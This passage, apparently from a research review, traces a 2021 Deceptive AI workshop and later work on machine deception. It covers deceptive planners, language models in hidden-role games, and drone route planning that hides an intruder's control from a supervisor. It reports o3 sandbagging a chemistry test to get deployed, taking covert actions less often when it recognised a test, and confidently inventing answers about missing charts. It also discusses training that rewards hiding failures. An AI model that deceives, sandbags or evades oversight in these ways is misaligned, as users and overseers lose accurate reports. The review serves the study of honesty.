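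2. **Orient.** It first imagines that the patrol is willing to help, and asks what the patrol would then do. One answer is to drive to the southern bridge. Next, it asks what the patrol would have to believe to go there, for example that the convoy is heading south. Finally, it looks for a way to create that belief. If the patrol can see only headlights at night, a few empty lorries on the southern road might be enough.
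3. **Decide.** It combines these into a plan: send the empty lorries south, wait for the patrol to move, then cross in the north.
4. **Act.** It carries out the plan and watches what happens. If the patrol stays where it is, the planner starts again.

Benke and colleagues call an opportunity like the headlights a deceptive affordance, meaning a feature of an object, an agent or the surroundings that makes a deceptive action possible. Whether a feature is a deceptive affordance depends on who is acting, since a convoy without spare lorries couldn't use the headlights this way.

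The paper reports no experiment and leaves the hardest steps open. A planner needs a good model of the patrol to work out which belief would make it move, and it may have to discover affordances by trying things out. The paper also suggests that the planner hardly needs a separate calculation of whether deception is worthwhile, because it will choose an honest plan if one achieves the goal with fewer drawbacks. That works only if the planner accounts for every drawback, including the loss of trust if someone discovers the deception. The planner's main advantage over a trained network is that its plans can be explained. An analyst could show a military officer which belief the plan was meant to create and why, which is much harder with the red soldier's network.

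### Impostors and sleepers

*Impostor GAN*, Nafees and colleagues' model of social media impersonation, is a generative adversarial network. A generator produces imitations, a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples, and each improves by training against the other. In a common version of such networks, the generator's reward is the log of the probability that the discriminator assigns to an imitation being real. This is close to the red soldier's bonus, since both depend on an observer's estimate of what the deceiver is. The trained discriminator might also help to catch impostors, but its training included only the generator's fakes, so it may miss a person who impersonates someone in a different way.

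*Deceptive Dreams* (Chen, 2021) considers nudges towards better sleep. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others. Chen cites research on nudges in health, on whether telling people about a nudge affects their sense of autonomy, and on deception in computer security.

Some nudges involve no deception. A phone that dims its screen at eleven creates no false belief, but a bedroom clock that secretly runs 20 minutes fast does. The clock would be benevolent deception in Bonnet and colleagues' sense if its designer expected the owner to benefit. It would lose its effect if the owner knew it was fast, while the dimmed screen might work just as well if the owner knew about it.

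### Language models in hidden-role games

Aitchison and colleagues asked how explicit communication would affect deception in their game. They designed a voting system for removing players but left it out because the agents never learned to use it well. Language models can argue, accuse and vote from the start, and by 2026 researchers had tested many of them in hidden-role games. Most of the detailed results below come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models deceive.

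These models also have an advantage over the red soldier because their training data includes human writing about lying and about these games. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester to Werewolf, rewards that role for deceiving others, and lets models write down lessons from their own games. DeepSeek-V3.1's notes came to include third-order deception strategies, one level deeper than the red soldier's training allowed. Aitchison and colleagues had stopped at the second order because earlier simulations found little benefit in going further. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models on three hidden-role games, with winning or losing as the only signal. The red soldier failed to learn deception in a similar condition, but these models already know a good deal about how people deceive.

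Language models seem to deceive mostly without outright lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors pose as crewmates and kill them. Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role, and Google's Gemini classified what the players said. Of the statements Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, such as claiming to have been nearby without really seeing anything, and 2.2 per cent were falsehoods. No type of deception predicted who won.

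The figure for equivocation may be too high. Gemini also applied these labels to crewmates, who had no hidden role to protect, so some of what it counted as deception may just be Llama 3.2's usual vagueness. Equivocation was also more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but those games may have had more meetings and therefore more talk.

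A player can also win in a deceptive role without much deception. Bauer (2026) tested five open models in Secret Hitler in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other. The fascist side wins by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed. Each model played at least 100 games with four scripted players. The human figures come from online games among experienced players.

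| Player | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| Humans | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The models did much better as Hitler than as the fascist, even though the two roles win or lose together. Bauer points out that a player with the Hitler role does best by seeming friendly and cooperative, and training has already taught these models to behave that way. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, this might not count as deception, since the model might have been just as agreeable with nothing to hide.

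Active concealment was harder. Bauer had Llama 3.3 guess each model's role from its messages and actions, and the models trained to reason at length hid their roles less well than the others. Their private reasoning occasionally leaked into the public chat. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step before each action also cut its win rate as a fascist from 55% to about 32%.

Bauer's results only partly support the conclusion that language models are poor fascists. R1 Distill won slightly more often as a fascist than the humans did, though against scripted opponents. Bauer writes in the abstract that fascist models consistently harmed their own side's position, but by the paper's measure three of the five helped it slightly. The models' games were shorter, at 7.6 to 8.4 rounds against 12.9 for humans, which Bauer attributes to the models voting yes too readily. Some of that difference could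 come from the number of players, since most of the human games had seven.

Win rates are therefore a poor measure of deception. For the AmongUs-X benchmark, Mirakhor (2026) instead asked players at fixed points during meetings what they believed, in more than 8,700 games with 21 families of models. This is similar to measuring how much probability blue soldiers give to the true roles, and it can show whether an impostor changed anyone's mind. That matters because stronger models may gain their advantage through what they say. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a 2023 study of the game Hoodwinked, in which stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, not because they acted differently.

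In all these games, the rules assign the deceptive role, but *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose it. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or to defect and sabotage the mission. The game has ten settings with the same rules, including a hospital, a loan business and a fantasy quest. Across more than 1,000 games with 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 per cent.

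Olson and colleagues gave defectors a higher expected score to compensate for the risk of being caught. A model that defects may therefore just be playing to win, which makes Claude's cooperation more informative than Gemini's defection. Their conclusion that all the models were willing to act unethically is harsh on Claude, whose cooperation rate rounded to 100 per cent in five of the ten settings. About nine tenths of Claude's defections came from two others, the fantasy quest and a crime story labelled "Reverse", which involved undercover police and in which defecting may not have been the unethical choice.

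Claude was also the most successful saboteur when it did defect, and it had the highest overall skill rating. Among the 12 models, those better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. As in the Among Us study, outright falsehoods were rare, making up at most 9 per cent of any model's successful deceptive speech. Olson and colleagues then tested versions of the open models altered to stop them refusing requests. These defected more often, especially the Gemma and DeepSeek models, but were worse at achieving their goals.

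## How is the workshop connected to later research on AI deception?

### What the organisers did next

The clearest connection is that the organisers kept working on deception together. Sarkadi now leads the Hybrid Intelligence and Deception Exploration (HIDE) group at the University of Lincoln, which lists Masters as a co-investigator. In 2026 Sarkadi, Masters and Peter McBurney, three of the four editors of the proceedings, published a short paper with Tom Wallis, *Inside Deception: How to Exploit a Target*.

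The organizers do not seem to have held a third Deceptive AI workshop. REPHRAIN's short biography *Stefan Sarkadi* credits Sarkadi with chairing the "first two iterations", which doesn't rule out later ones. But Sarkadi counted only two in a 2024 paper, and Masters, in a later statement as a candidate for a conference board, lists a different series immediately after the 2021 meeting.

That series is RaD-AI, on rebellious and disobedient agents. It reached its fifth workshop in May 2026, with Masters among the organisers and Sarkadi among the invited speakers. Mirsky's call for papers, *Second Call for Papers and Extended Deadline* (2026), questions the assumption that a good agent always complies, and cites the rule that an agent should never deceive its operator as an example. A driverless car that refuses to reverse because a child is behind it disobeys openly, whereas Castelfranchi's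 well-meaning assistant, which misleads its user for the user's own good, would disobey by deceiving.

The organisers also found a larger audience for theory of mind. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-edited, collects the papers from a workshop in Singapore, including *Inside Deception*. That workshop drew more than 60 submissions, compared with 16 for the two Deceptive AI workshops combined.

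Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, warned of fully autonomous deceptive agents, which would form their own reasons to deceive and find their own ways of doing it. Such an agent would understand how its words change other people's beliefs and would have a motive for changing them. Sarkadi excluded from this category chatbots that follow a human's script and "stochastic parrots", a critical name for language models that produce sentences without grasping what they mean. The bot that sold John an addictive drug would qualify if it had worked out for itself that John's ignorance would win the sale, but not if its owner had written the sales pitch.

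Sarkadi defined deception as an intentional process in which one agent gets another to believe something the first believes to be false, in order to achieve a further goal. Neither of the workshop's formal definitions required a further goal. The woman who wears her grandmother's ring out of fondness deceives the man opposite her by Bonnet and colleagues' definition. She does not deceive him by Sarkadi's, because she isn't trying to achieve anything through his mistake.

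Sarkadi's main complaint in the paper was that AI researchers had studied deception piecemeal. Sarkadi also thought they had neglected it. A search of AI publications since 2000, run in January 2022, found 1,480 with "deception" in the title or abstract and 10,493 with "trust". Sarkadi's framework, DAMAS, was only a proposal. It would simulate whole societies of people and machines, partly to help intelligence analysts. For example, if three anonymous accounts reported that a bank was about to fail, they might be lying, repeating someone else's lie or describing a real problem. A simulation could show what else an analyst should expect to see in each case. Sarkadi hoped that this would make the analysis free of bias, which seems too optimistic, since the results would depend on the analysts' assumptions about the simulated agents.

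Sarkadi judged the workshop's papers too narrow, arguing that logical accounts such as Sakama's and Bonnet and colleagues' were rigorous but left out degrees of trust, bias and theory of mind. Sarkadi also argued that work on strategies, including Benke and colleagues' planner and Aitchison and colleagues' game, assumed the agents' changing knowledge instead of modelling it. This second criticism is harsh, because Benke and colleagues' planner works out what the enemy would have to believe, and Aitchison and colleagues trained their agents to predict what other players thought of them.

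Sarkadi has studied language models even though he excludes them from the category of autonomous deceivers. The HIDE Lab's publications include a 2023 paper on ChatGPT and a 2025 study of how people perceive deceptive behaviour by language models. Sarkadi also co-authored *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), which presents agents that can notice they are being deceived without understanding how, and can deter the deceiver with a credible threat. Similarly, a card player who can't see how his opponent cheats can still notice that he loses too often, and threaten to leave the table. In two kinds of game, the method led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation by more sophisticated opponents.

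### Who cites the workshop?

Some later research on AI deception shares authors with the workshop, which shows continuity but not influence on other researchers. Sarkadi's 2024 paper cites the proceedings and the 2021 papers by Sakama, Bonnet, Benke, Aitchison and their colleagues, but Sarkadi had edited the proceedings, so these citations are little evidence of how other readers used them.

The workshop has a clearer link to later research on deceptive path planning, a field Masters helped to found. The problem is to reach one destination while keeping an observer unsure which of several it is. For example, a van carrying cash might drive towards one bank and turn off late for another. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) credits Masters and Sebastian Sardina with formalising the problem in 2017. The 2017 paper also introduced the last deceptive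 point, the place on the route after which the true destination becomes the observer's best guess.

One later paper in this area, *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2024), does cite the workshops. It describes a hypothetical intruder who takes over a team of delivery drones and wants at least one to land at a chosen location without the supervisor noticing that the drones have changed their behaviour. Bad weather sometimes blows drones off course, so a strange route does not prove that someone has taken them over.

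Probine and colleagues measured how suspicious a drone's behaviour is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour the supervisor assigned:

KL = Σ P<sub>deceptive</sub>(path) × log [P<sub>deceptive</sub>(path) / P<sub>assigned</sub>(path)]

The sum runs over all possible paths. The fraction is large when a path is much likelier under the intruder's instructions than under the supervisor's, so a low total means that the drone's path seldom reveals whose instructions it is following. The method makes the most suspicious drone as unsuspicious as possible while keeping the team's chance of success above a set level. In one simulation with two drones, that level was 60 per cent. Under the supervisor's instructions, the drones had a 0.9 per cent and a 9 per cent chance of landing at the intruder's location. Under the deceptive instructions, these rose to 23 and 48 per cent, so the chance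 that at least one succeeded was 1 − 0.77 × 0.52, or about 60 per cent. The second drone took on more of the risk because its normal route already suited the task better.

This resembles two papers in the proceedings. The red soldier's bonus in Rescue the General also depends on the log of a ratio of probabilities, and Probine and colleagues' second method uses decoys, somewhat like the shills that Pettinati and colleagues used. Probine and colleagues cite both papers, but only when surveying related work, and nothing in their paper suggests that they built on the proceedings. They took their measure of suspicion from Karabag's earlier research on deceiving supervisors.

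Two papers from 2026 cite nothing from the proceedings. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an observer that learns from experience. In each of 400 rounds, a neural network saw roughly the first half of an agent's route, predicted which of five destinations it was heading for, and was then given the answer. Existing deceptive planners did worse as the observer improved. Changing an agent's routes after each round was not enough to keep up with the observer, so Cao and colleagues trained their agent to anticipate what the observer would learn next, and it continued to deceive the observer. The same problem had appeared in 2021 in Rescue the General, where the blue soldiers eventually learned to play just as well against deceptive opponents. Cao and colleagues seem to have reached the problem through the planning literature.

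Fang and colleagues' planner chooses a short stretch of route at a time, so agents can change their goals or their style of deception along the way. In one simulation, three volleyball players run towards one side of the net to draw the blockers while a fourth keeps the real line of attack open. This loosely resembles the shills, but the only link to them is indirect, through Fang and colleagues' citation of Probine and colleagues.

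| Later paper | What it cites from the proceedings | Other work it cites by the 2021 organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Probine and colleagues | Aitchison and colleagues; Pettinati and colleagues | One paper by Masters |
| Cao and colleagues | Nothing | Six papers by Masters, one by Sarkadi |
| Fang and colleagues | Nothing | Two papers by Masters |

Three papers are a small sample, but they come from a field where one would expect researchers to read the workshop's papers. Masters clearly influenced that field, mainly through work published elsewhere, some of it years before the workshop.

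Similarities between definitions of deception need the same care, because they may come from a common source. Sarkadi and an overview of language models from Ruhr University Bochum both quote the philosopher James Mahon's work on defining deception. Sakama and Ward and colleagues both drew on Thomas Carson. Ward and colleagues acknowledged earlier definitions from game theory and from symbolic AI, the tradition to which the workshop's logical papers belong, but wrote that there was still no overarching theory of deception for agents that learn. The workshop's call for papers had included a similar complaint two years earlier, that no theory dominated.

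### Deception that nobody asked for

Most of the 2021 papers began with an agent meant to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues rewarded the red soldier for misleading others, and Benke and colleagues designed a planner for military deception. Researchers are still doing such work. In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*, Baarslag (2026) invited them to build bargaining agents that try to mislead their opponents, much as Castelfranchi had predicted.

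Safety researchers mostly ask whether ordinary training can make a system deceptive when nobody intended it to be. This could happen, for example, if human raters or automatic checks score a model's confident report of a finished task higher than an admission that part of it failed. If they can't tell when the confident report is false, training rewards concealment, even though the developers wanted only finished tasks. The workshop's papers came closest to this problem with the green player in Rescue the General, which hid its role without being rewarded for hiding it.

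For *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI tested one version of it by asking models questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. In Sakama's terms, inventing a figure from a missing chart is closer to a bluff than a lie, because the model has no information about what the chart showed. OpenAI also estimated that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, o3 deceived users in 4.8 per cent of responses and GPT-5's reasoning model did so in 2.1 per cent.

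Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for more deliberate behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly in a test on purpose, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings. In one, a model could discover that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well on a chemistry test. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases. After the team trained it to reason about written principles against such behaviour, it did so in 0.4 per cent.

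The researchers built the settings to tempt o3, so the 13 per cent does not estimate how often it deceived ordinary users. The fall to 0.4 per cent may overstate the improvement, because the models often recognised that they were in a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Still, o3 acted covertly although nobody had trained it to, whereas red never learned to deceive without its bonus. Both o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

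A model can also deceive by leaving something out, but whether it does depends partly on what the user believes. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to check her accounts against a folder of receipts, and the receipts for March are missing. The model lists the errors it found but doesn't mention March. By Sakama's definition, it deceives her if she wrongly concludes that the March accounts are fine and would not have done so if the model had mentioned the missing receipts. If she already knew they were missing, the omission did not deceive her.

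Ward and colleagues' definition also requires intent. If the model would have mentioned March had the shopkeeper been certain to accept the report anyway, that would suggest it left March out to get the report accepted. If it would have left March out regardless, it may simply write incomplete reports. Telling the model to report missing receipts would not show which explanation is right, because a careless model might improve as much as one that was hiding its failures. A more revealing test would keep the receipts missing and vary how much admitting this lowers the model's score. If the model leaves out the gap mainly when the penalty is large, the case for calling the omission strategic is much stronger.

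### Does the earlier formal work still help?

Testers can use Sakama's four types of deception to check for omissions as well as false statements, and to separate failures that need different remedies. A model that bluffs about a missing chart may need training to admit ignorance, while one that knows the answer and states the opposite needs a different remedy.

Testers can also use such distinctions without first settling whether machines have minds. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's answers to neutral factual questions, which show what it treats as true, with its answers under pressure to say something else. It counts a contradiction between the two as a lie. This is a practical version of the requirement that a liar disbelieves what he says. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a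 test of accuracy alone would have missed. The requirement is much older than the workshop, though, so the example supports the formal approach more than the workshop's own contribution.

The main objection to the earlier work is that it stipulates what a bot knows, which is what safety researchers most need to find out. Testers have to infer from a model's behaviour or internal workings whether it noticed that the receipts were missing, and a model may behave as if it knows something in one setting and not in another. Bonnet and colleagues also require the deceiver to know that its choice guarantees the victim's belief, a condition that fits a model writing for millions of strangers even less well.

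Sarkadi's category of autonomous deceivers has a related difficulty, because it excludes systems that don't understand what they say, and researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. A developer who waited for this to be settled before acting could leave the shopkeeper's accounts unchecked. Behavioural definitions such as Park and colleagues' allow action sooner, but they also count as deception some cases where nothing inside the system resembles a plan to deceive.

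The definitions also can't be used to predict when deception will appear. A logician can state exactly what would make a silence deceptive, but not whether another month of training will make a model silent more often. Finding that out requires experiments that vary the rewards in training and compare the results. Aitchison and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind in 2021 when they trained red players with and without the bonus. Their paper is therefore a closer precedent for today's safety research than the two logical ones, even though they set out to produce deception rather than prevent it.
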